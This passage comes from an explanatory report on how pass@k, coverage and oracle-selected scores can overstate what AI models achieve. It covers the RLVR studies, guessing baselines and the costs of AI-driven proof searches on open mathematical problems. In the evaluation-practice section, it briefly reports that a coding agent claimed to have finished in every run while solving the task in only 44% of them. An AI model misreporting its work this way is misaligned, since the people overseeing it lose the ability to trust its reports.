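It also compares the figure with five samples from one weaker model, Qwen3-235B, on 497 of the problems. A single sample was right 37.0% of the time, and at least one of five was right on 46.9% of the problems. According to the abstract, this "reaches the same ceiling" as the eleven models. The gains are similar, at 9.9 points for the five samples and 11.25 for the eleven models, but the ceilings are nearly 14 points apart, allowing for the different sets of problems. Only 37.4% of the problems had at least three correct samples out of five, so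 most of the gain came from occasional successes that a user would have to recognise.

In one of the paper's experiments, when a program failed any of the public examples, Dan showed the model the failures and asked for a new version. This raised Qwen3-235B from 37.8% to 42.7% on the full set. The gain is about half the size of the oracle gain, but a user could get it because it requires no hidden information.

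When a table includes a score higher than every individual model's, and no router or voting rule explains it, the score nearly always comes from using an oracle to select answers.

People do the same thing informally when they run a system several times and show the best result. If an agent completes a task one time in ten, someone who runs it twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to put in a video. The video is genuine, but a viewer who tries the agent once will probably see it fail, so it matters whether the person showing the result says how many runs there were.

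### What o3's 1,024 samples were

The opposite mistake is to assume that any score involving many samples relied on an oracle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model, tested on 100 unpublished puzzles from the first ARC-AGI set, scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

Some readers took the higher figure to be pass@1024, with a puzzle counted as solved if any sample was right. Others thought o3 must have chosen an answer by voting or scoring. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, wrote that o3 "took 1,024 attempts at each task", which describes the sampling fairly but easily leads readers to think the figure is pass@1024.

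The official report lists the number of samples, the tokens and the cost, but doesn't explain how OpenAI's system got from 1,024 samples to an answer. It suggests that some evaluator model guided the search, but labels this as speculation. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the more expensive run apparently drew more samples of the same length.

The benchmark's rules are better evidence. ARC-AGI allows two guesses, and *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* describes how other entrants' systems narrow many candidates to two by voting or other methods. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Ryan Greenblatt drew about 8,000 programs per puzzle and submitted three, chosen by a vote among the programs that reproduced the examples. The pass@1024 reading is very probably wrong, because nothing in the report suggests that ARC Prize departed from its usual rule for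 o3. Under that rule, 87.5% is a selected accuracy with two guesses allowed.

Customers still could not get that score. The 1,024-sample setting cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, against $26 for the other setting. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI released four months later scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said the released version did not offer the preview's level of computing. The released o3 was also a different model, so computing alone may not explain the drop.

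The same tests made it easy to pick favourable runs. At its high setting, the released o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize noticed that the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be easier, and kept the result off the leaderboard. Counting the missing answers as wrong lowers the score to about 30%.

### Rules and disclosures that help

A benchmark can prevent much of this by limiting how many answers entrants can submit. ARC-AGI-2 accepts two answers per test grid and gives entrants' programs twelve hours on four graphics processors for all 240 hidden puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) estimates that this compute limit allows one current model, Qwen3.8-27B, about 62,000 tokens per grid, enough for one long attempt but not for a second of the same length.

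SWE-bench relies on entrants' declarations. In 2025, its submission checklist asked them to confirm that their system had attempted each issue only once and had not used knowledge of the benchmark's tests. The second condition is also needed because a system could submit a single patch chosen with the help of the hidden tests.

Laboratories can describe their selection rule, as Anthropic did when it announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It gave two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 63.7% for the ordinary setup and 70.3% for one with more computing. For the higher score, the system wrote several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic said it used no information from the hidden tests. Readers can therefore tell that 70.3% is a selected accuracy, but they can't work out how much computing it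 required because the announcement didn't include the number of patches.

Papers can report both numbers as long as they label them. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports pass@1000 as a diagnostic and majority-vote accuracy as the model's score. The DisasterBench audit likewise recommends reporting oracle and selected accuracy separately. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing whichever measure treats failure as the deployment would. Jarmak also gives a reason not to trust an agent's claim that it has finished. In a set of 1,750 runs, one model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them.

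For a score that comes without such a description, these questions usually reveal whether an oracle helped:

- How many attempts did the system make at each problem, and how many answers did it hand over?
- Who or what picked the answer that counted, and would a user have the same help?
- If the system could retry, how did it know when to stop?
- Did the system it is compared with get the same number of attempts and the same checker?
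- What happened to the runs that failed, timed out or never appeared in the results?
- Does the stated cost include the discarded attempts and the judging?

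## What coverage at large sample counts shows about a model

Some researchers deliberately use an oracle to find the correct sample. They want to know which problems a model can solve at all, and for that purpose it may not matter that no user could get the same score.

The main dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model attempts problems many times, an automatic check marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. This often raises pass@1 a great deal in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that the base model (the same model before RLVR) could not.

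Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled base and RLVR-trained models up to 1,024 times per problem. The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach, but also leaves it unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

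### The case for coverage

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 1% of its attempts and never solves another, and that after training it solves both half the time. Pass@1 rises by almost the same amount on each, 49 points on the first and 50 on the second. With 256 samples, coverage rises from 92% to nearly 100% on the first problem and from zero to nearly 100% on the second. The gains in coverage, unlike those in pass@1, show that the base model could already solve the first problem but not the second.

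Majority voting would not show this, because the base model's rare correct answer to the first problem would almost always lose the vote. Yue and colleagues preferred coverage to voting or a reward model because a selection rule can miss a correct answer, so its score depends on both what the model can produce and how well the rule picks. They write that they use pass@k "not to assess practical utility", so they don't present coverage as a success rate that users would see.

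They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, a trained 7B model solved 19 at least once. Its base model solved the same 19 and four more. On about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 20 and the base model solved 23, with 19 in common.

Coverage can also show that training has expanded the range of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation. Its coverage was clearly higher than its base model's, even at large k, so the measure doesn't automatically favour base models.

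Lucky guesses could still explain the base models' lead, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning. On GSM8K, a base model got 25 questions right at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. On AIME, they removed 12 of the 30 questions because a model sometimes guessed the answer without any reasoning. Of the remaining 18, the base model solved seven in less than 5% of its attempts. Five of those seven had valid reasoning, one did not, and one was unclear because the solution skipped steps.

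The base models' rare successes on these questions were therefore mostly real solutions. The same check on the trained models found valid reasoning for 23 of 25 questions on GSM8K and four of six on AIME. These checks can't show which model covers more, because they included so few questions and each model had a different set of hard questions.

The loss also varies more than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues trained one 7B model with six RLVR algorithms and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. At k = 256, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly higher than the base. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, all six did.

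The loss was clearer when they trained for longer with GRPO, the most widely used RLVR algorithm.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by only three more points and lowered coverage by more than four.

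### How far guessing gets

An answer key also gives credit for lucky guesses. If a question has M equally likely answers, the chance that k random guesses include the right one is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 8 guesses | 32 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,024 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 90% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 24% | 66% | 97% | over 99.99% |
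| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 64% |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the bottom row applies to them. Yue and colleagues tested AIME with k as high as 1,024, and at that k random guessing would solve about 64% of the questions.

Some models have lower coverage on multiple-choice questions than random guessing would. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Coverage at k = 32 was between 50% and 85%, depending on the model and its training, while random guessing would score 99.99%. The models must have kept choosing wrong options on many questions, so a model could raise its coverage on this test just by spreading its answers over more of the options.

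A difference in the variety of answers can also produce, by itself, the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. Suppose neither the base model nor the trained model can solve a set of questions, but each can narrow the answer down to 200 plausible numbers. The base model spreads its answers evenly over all 200. The trained model gives only ten of them for each question, and those ten are no more likely to be right than the others. Both models are right 0.5% of the time with one sample. With 1,024 samples, the base model's coverage is 99.4% and the trained model's is about 5%, although neither is better at identifying the correct answer.

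Yue and colleagues tested whether reduced variety explained their result. They raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable, on average, as the base model's. The trained model still had lower coverage at large k, which makes reduced variety a less likely explanation. But the average covers every token in a solution, so it may be a poor measure of how many different final answers the model produces on a hard question.

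The base model also overtook the trained one at large sample counts on tasks where guessing is much harder. A program can't easily pass a full set of tests by luck, and many Minerva questions have free-form answers. On AIME, the base model overtook the trained one even without the 12 guessable questions. Guessing could account for much of a score at k = 1,024 on AIME, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

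Guessing may also explain part of the 57% coverage that Pythia-160M reached on MATH with 10,000 answers per problem. MATH has no fixed list of possible answers, but many of its answers are small whole numbers, which a weak model can guess without solving the problem. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind rare correct answers from a much larger model on easier problems, so their check doesn't show how many of Pythia's correct answers came from sound reasoning.

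A smaller k limits the effect of guessing. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the chance that at least one of k random guesses is correct stays below 5% up to k = 51. With 30 answers, it stays below 5% only at k = 1, and with four it is already 25% at k = 1. A more realistic baseline is the same model answering k times without reasoning, which is close to how Yue and colleagues identified guessable questions. This baseline would also include educated guesses, which the formula leaves out.

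### Counting how often a model succeeds

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) proposed Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's samples are correct. On questions A, B and C from the start of this report, where the model was right 80%, 30% and 10% of the time, Cover@0.05 is 100%, Cover@0.2 is 67% and Cover@0.5 is 33%. Liu and colleagues proposed a similar measure in 2024, mainly to test whether models answer consistently.

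Coverage turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. Take one problem with success rate p. Its coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is zero when p is zero. The derivative of this expression with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so integrating the derivative from 0 to p gives back the coverage:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral adds up a weight for every threshold that the problem meets, since the problem meets all thresholds from 0 to p. Averaging over all the problems replaces "this problem meets the threshold" with the share of problems that do, which is Cover@τ:

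pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ. For the three questions, Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.1, 67% from there to 0.3, 33% from there to 0.8, and 0% above that. The average is 0.1 × 100% + 0.2 × 67% + 0.5 × 33%, or 40%, the same as pass@1 in the original example.

As k grows, the weight moves towards very low success rates.

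| k | Half the weight is on success rates below | Weight on success rates below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 8 | 8.3% | 8% |
| 32 | 2.1% | 28% |
| 256 | 0.27% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 0.07% | over 99.99% |

At k = 256, a problem that a model solves 5% of the time counts almost exactly as much as one it always solves, while a problem it solves 0.5% of the time counts much more than one it never solves.

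The weights are never negative, so a model with a higher Cover@τ at every threshold must also have higher coverage at every k. If a base model overtakes a trained one at large k, it must therefore solve more problems at some thresholds. Cover@τ is consistent with the finding of Yue and colleagues, and it can show how low those thresholds are.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five RLVR methods on computer-generated maths problems from the OMEGA collection, then tested it on problems that differed systematically from the training problems. The figures below are averages over five types of problem.

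| Model | Pass@1 | Solved at least 20% of the time | Solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 17.0% | 20.9% | 11.9% |
| GSPO | 18.0% | 20.3% | 15.4% |
| PPO | 18.4% | 22.7% | 13.7% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

All five trained models outperformed the original model at both thresholds. The original model reliably solved only about one problem in a hundred. KL-Cov, which did best, is designed to keep the model's output varied during training.

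On probability, one of the five problem types, the original model overtook the trained ones at large k. Its lead came from problems it solved less than 1% of the time, and its Cover@τ had dropped sharply by τ = 2.5%. A related set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and the original model found every answer at least once in 8,192 samples. Random guessing among 30 answers is right 3.3% of the time. If the first set had about as many possible answers, much of the original model's lead on that set came from problems on which it did no better than chance.

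Training didn't always make the model more reliable. On integration problems from another collection, Reasoning Gym, the GRPO variant with the bonus scored below the original model at both thresholds. The best method depended on the threshold, with GRPO ahead at 20% and KL-Cov at 80%. τ has no natural value, so a comparison at a single threshold can be as misleading as one at a single k. Another limitation is that Cover@τ checks only the final answer.

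### Requiring correct reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses lucky answers with a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the final answer and the reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. CoT-Pass@K uses the usual pass@k formula with this smaller number of correct samples.

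One example is an AIME question about a rhombus centred at the origin, with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the question doesn't say, and then placed its centre on the hyperbola. It still reached the correct answer, 480. Pass@k counts this sample as a success, but CoT-Pass@K doesn't because it also requires the reasoning to be correct.

An earlier version with the same title, by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes an AIME question about a tetrahedron. The base model put wrong values into its volume formula, never finished the calculation, and then gave the correct answer, 104. It may have guessed the number or memorized it during training.

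Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k as k grew, which matches what Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 questions, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

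The reversal didn't extend to every benchmark. On MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition questions, the two models were close at large k. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had reported the 9-point lead for a base model, the trained model showed no improvement even by the new measure. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because DAPO-Qwen-32B trained only on maths problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers. That is plausible, but it also means the lucky-guess explanation fits the results best on benchmarks whose answers are easiest to guess.

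There were too many solutions for people to read, so the result depends on a model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, that judged each one three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for solutions it accepted at least once, at least twice, and all three times. As with the SWE-bench judges, repeated judging doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Two kinds of error by the judge would affect the comparison in opposite directions:

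- Accepting bad reasoning helps whichever model has more lucky answers, probably the base model. As with weak tests, the effect grows with the number of samples.
- Rejecting good but sketchy reasoning hurts a model that skips steps. The judge's instructions listed missing steps as a type of error, so a base model's short but sound solution could fail.

On some questions, a model gave a few correct answers but the judge accepted none of its reasoning. Wen and colleagues read some of these solutions and agreed with the judge's rejections, which makes the second error less of a concern, at least on AIME.

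Their finding is compatible with the valid reasoning that Yue and colleagues found for five of six hard AIME questions. Yue and colleagues had already removed 12 guessable questions, and they studied a smaller model. A base model can produce sound solutions to most hard-to-guess questions and still get many of its other correct answers by luck.

RLVR doesn't remove faulty reasoning either. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and looked at training questions the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers to a typical such question.

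### Why training can shrink or expand coverage

How GRPO works helps explain why studies disagree. For each training problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often eight. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The algorithm then computes each attempt's advantage,

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

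Wen and colleagues used this formula to show how a reward based only on answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use faulty reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.44. Sound attempts have an average advantage of about +1.5 and faulty ones about −0.4, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward doesn't check it. This works only if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does.

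Training also requires a mixture of right and wrong answers in the group. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A group of eight contains no correct attempt 43% of the time when the model's success rate on a problem is 10%, and 92% of the time when it is 1%. Training therefore seldom rewards rare solutions, which matter most for coverage at large k.

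Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that coverage shrinks because training on other problems keeps changing the model and making its output less varied while it still gets no reward on a hard problem. The rare correct solution may disappear before the model has produced it often enough for training to reinforce it. Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 was 73.0% with this remedy, 68.3% with ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

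The explanation is plausible, but the paper is weak evidence for it. On both Omni-MATH and MATH500, its results at k = 1 and k = 256 for the base model and the first GRPO run are identical to those of Yue and colleagues, so they don't independently confirm the loss. The paper also reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 problems that the base model had rarely solved, but elsewhere it gives an average of 201 lost problems of all kinds. The two numbers can't both be right for the same set of problems.

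Other researchers have addressed the problem of all-wrong groups to expand coverage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find the limits of what a model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to ten problems it had solved only after many attempts and ten it hadn't solved at all. After that they trained it with GRPO, and they repeated the whole process three times.

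Across five models and three benchmarks, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with effects ranging from a loss of 18 points to a gain of 24. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. The new method led to success in 226 of these cases, but also to failure on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

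Some of the base scores look too low, however. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge mathematical reasoning, scored 0% on the 2024 AIME questions with one sample and 16.7% with 256. Perhaps many of its answers exceeded the length limit, or the grading program couldn't parse them. If so, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish and format answers. The method also depends on solutions from another model, so its success fits the earlier finding that distillation can expand coverage where RLVR alone often doesn't.

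To get more varied attempts without giving the model any solutions, Le and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reword each training question in three ways and grouped the attempts at all four versions together. Fewer groups then had attempts that were all right or all wrong. They tested four small models on six benchmarks at k = 32. Ordinary GRPO beat the base model in all 24 combinations, by 0.8 to 13.4 points, and the new method beat GRPO in all 24. On the 2024 AIME questions, a 4B model scored 45.4% before training, 46.5% after GRPO and 57.4% after the new method.

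These gains show that, at a given k, the choice of training method can matter more than whether a model was trained with RLVR. They are compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models often overtook the trained ones only with more than 32 samples.

Results on programming also differ between training recipes. Yue and colleagues tested two RLVR-trained coding models on LiveCodeBench and found the same loss at large k as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested two others, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B, and found gains that mostly lasted up to k = 1,024. They measured these gains with ordinary pass@k, which doesn't depend on a model's judgement of the reasoning. Both models started from the same distilled model. In mathematics, Skywork's version was no better than that distilled model at large k, even by CoT-Pass@K.

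### What "can solve" could mean

In the weakest sense of "can," a model can solve a problem if it has any chance of writing a correct solution. This is nearly always true, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. But many experiments, including theirs, exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, so the software settings can determine whether the model can produce a solution at all. Pythia's score on MATH comes close to measuring ability in only this weakest sense.

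A more useful meaning of "can solve" is that the model would produce a correct solution within a stated number of attempts, for someone with a checker that could recognise it. Coverage measures this directly, and k should be the number of attempts that person could make. For programs and other answers that are hard to guess, results at k = 128 to 1,024 show that base models can solve, in this sense, more problems than some of their RLVR-trained versions and fewer than others. AIME scores at k = 1,024 support claims about solving only if the reasoning is also checked, and the same is true of scores on four-option questions even at k = 8.

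"Can solve" might also mean that the model can work out the answer by valid reasoning, even if it rarely does. One sound solution is enough to show this, and most of the rarely solved questions that were checked by hand had at least one. The evidence comparing base and trained models is mixed. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scores higher than the base model on AIME, about the same on easier competition questions, and no higher on Minerva.

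Saying that someone can solve a type of problem usually means that they would normally succeed if asked. Pass@1 and Cover@τ at high thresholds come closest to measuring this, and RLVR usually improves these measures a lot, as it did on OMEGA.

A claim that one model can solve more problems than another needs to specify a value of k or τ. With one sample per problem on Omni-MATH, the model with 450 steps of GRPO training solved 28.3% of problems and its base model solved 10.2%. With 256 samples per problem, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained model solved 63.9%.

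## When coverage is the right number to report

Coverage at a stated k is a practical success rate for anyone who can recognise a correct answer and has the resources to make all k attempts. The engineer with the padlocks met both conditions, as do people doing some real tasks. For a few other tasks, coverage is useful for planning even though no user would get that score.

### Answers that anyone can check

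The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be undone near that point. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone everywhere, so two different inputs never give the same output.

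In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that breaks this rule. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Terence Tao calls checking this "an extremely quick verification" in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), and a student who can differentiate polynomials could do it by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

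An answer like this is right or wrong regardless of how many attempts failed before it. But an answer that is quick to check can still be hard to find. Tao counts 1,299 coefficients that all have to cancel out, while a polynomial of the map's degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map. Extra samples raise coverage at a useful rate only if the model already has a reasonable chance of writing a correct answer.

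Formal proofs are also quick to check, as long as the formal statement is the intended one. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that takes a statement in Lean, has a model search for a proof, and returns the finished file. Writing the attempts takes 86% of the running time, and checking them in Lean takes 9%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, model charges are $0.17 per problem, including failed attempts.

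When answers are this easy to check, the number of attempts can be a poor measure of effort. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) kept a model working on each proof, with error messages from Lean after every edit, until a checker accepted the proof or the money ran out. A successful attempt could take up to 95 hours, or up to 1,123 rounds of summarising what had failed and starting again, but it still counts as pass@1. Two rival systems also have pass@1 scores, although one can revise its proof plan 16 times within an attempt and the other can go through 50 rounds.

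Moalla and colleagues therefore replace k with a budget in dollars. They count the problems that a system proves within the budget and average the cost over all problems, including the failures. One long attempt per problem proved 598 of PutnamBench's 672 statements, for an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, a more elaborate system using the same model, proved 597 with the best of four attempts, for $1.47 per problem. The single attempt cost only about a quarter less, so comparing one attempt with four would exaggerate the difference in effort.

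They are less careful in another comparison. For the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition, they compare the $81.52 they spent on their successful run with another system's $1,000 budget. A budget is a spending limit, not the amount spent, so these figures don't show how much cheaper their run was.

### The price of a discovery

A proof of an open conjecture has to be found only once. Mathematicians can keep it and discard the failed attempts, so coverage measures what they care about. However, the computation used to find the proof includes every failed attempt, both on that conjecture and on those that stayed open.

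*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether models can prove or disprove open conjectures in Lean. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. In the main test, each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

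The evaluators had calculated the unreleased model's costs using another model's lower prices, so its failed attempts actually ran to about $550. They later recomputed the costs and dropped a third success, which had cost $405. That disproof was as valid as the others, but the score was meant to measure what the model could do with $300.

They then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. It resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

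| Conjecture | Attempts that resolved it | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | none | |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts, and the average cost per resolved conjecture was about $44,000. An AI disproved Conjecture #1, which dates from 1931, in a run costing $405, but nobody could have bought the disproof for that amount, because nobody knew beforehand which conjectures would be resolved or which attempts would succeed.

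The cost per resolution also rises as the search goes on. The main test cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two resolutions. The later attempts used most of the money and added three more resolutions. Conjectures #74 and #126 were resolved on every attempt, so the first attempt at each would have been enough. The six disproofs of #74 contain three different arguments, which may interest mathematicians, but coverage sensibly counts the conjecture once.

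Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the extra attempts followed no fixed protocol, so five out of 68 isn't a pass@k score that can be compared with another model's. The $220,000 also leaves out human work. Bloom had to choose the problems, make sure the formal statements matched them, and write explanations of the proofs.

Published costs often leave out more than this. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. It puts the cost per problem at a few hundred dollars. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per problem resolved. The real figure may be higher, because unsuccessful searches continued for up to 3,000 rounds.

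They also found that a much simpler agent could resolve all nine problems. But they tried it only on those nine, which they had picked because the full agent had resolved them. The result shows that the simple agent can find proofs of this kind, but not how many of the 353 problems it would have resolved.

### When experts have to do the checking

Suppose an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and a fraction *p* of attempts are correct. A correct answer then takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so its expected cost is (*a* + *v*)/*p*.

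If each attempt at a proof costs $10 and 1% of attempts are correct, a correct proof costs about $1,001 when a proof checker can check each attempt for one cent. It costs about $51,000 when an expert charges $500 to read each attempt, and nearly all of that goes to reading wrong proofs.

A model can read the proofs first and pass on only those that it accepts. If it accepts a fraction t of correct proofs and f of wrong ones, it passes on a fraction s = p·t + (1 − p)·f of all attempts, and the expected cost becomes

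(a + s·v) / (p·t).

A model that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones passes about 11% of attempts on to the expert. The price of a correct proof falls to about $6,800, plus the cost of running the model. That is a large saving, but the expert still reads about ten wrong proofs for each correct one.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Its built-in checker narrowed the responses to 212 that might be correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, cut these to 27, which specialists then examined closely.

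Of the 212 responses, 12 were ambiguous, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to pose, usually because the agent had misread a definition or the website's wording was faulty. For nine of the remaining 13, a solution already existed in the literature. So the mathematicians had to sort through 212 responses to find four that seemed to be new, and their own experts judged that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself.

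Finding out whether somebody had already solved a problem was harder than checking the proofs. It was the longest step, and it reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to four. A formal proof wouldn't have shown whether a solution was new. The mathematicians also didn't always agree about correctness. Four of the five who graded one solution accepted it, but the fifth still considered a step too loose after they had discussed it.

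In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their research but whose proofs they haven't published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round with formal grading, held between March and June 2026. Four AI systems submitted 39 proofs for ten problems, and two or three of the thirty referees read each proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the organisers paid the graders, who met at Harvard for two days. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

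At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. This figure relies on the referees as an oracle, because a mathematician given all the proofs would still have had to work out which were sound. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the system that did best, with six acceptable proofs. A single query per problem to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost about $12 each, produced four acceptable proofs in total. The referees had to read many flawed proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) leaves out the weakest system and every proof on which the referees disagreed, and 13 of the remaining 16 proofs were flawed.

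The third round, whose solutions came out in October 2026, used a scoring scale from −1 to 1. Each system had 24 hours and one submission per problem. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil got nine problems right and GPT-6 Astra seven. Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, got three right and submitted nothing on five others, each of which scored zero. ProofCouncil's nine out of ten is a selected accuracy, because nobody used the correct answers to choose among several submissions.

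The checking can also fall to people outside the project. *Bolzano* (2026) reports 3,800 automated attempts at open problems, which yielded a few hundred solutions. The team sent these to the researchers who had posed the problems in their papers. Some of those researchers plan to use the results, and four confirmed solutions answer questions from papers at a leading theoretical computer science conference. But any estimate of the work behind the few hundred solutions should include the hours those researchers spent reading them, including any wrong ones.

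### Choosing problems to train on

GRPO, the usual RLVR algorithm, learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong attempts. The share of such groups is pass@k − pass^k, where k is the number of attempts in a group, pass@k is the chance that at least one is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are.

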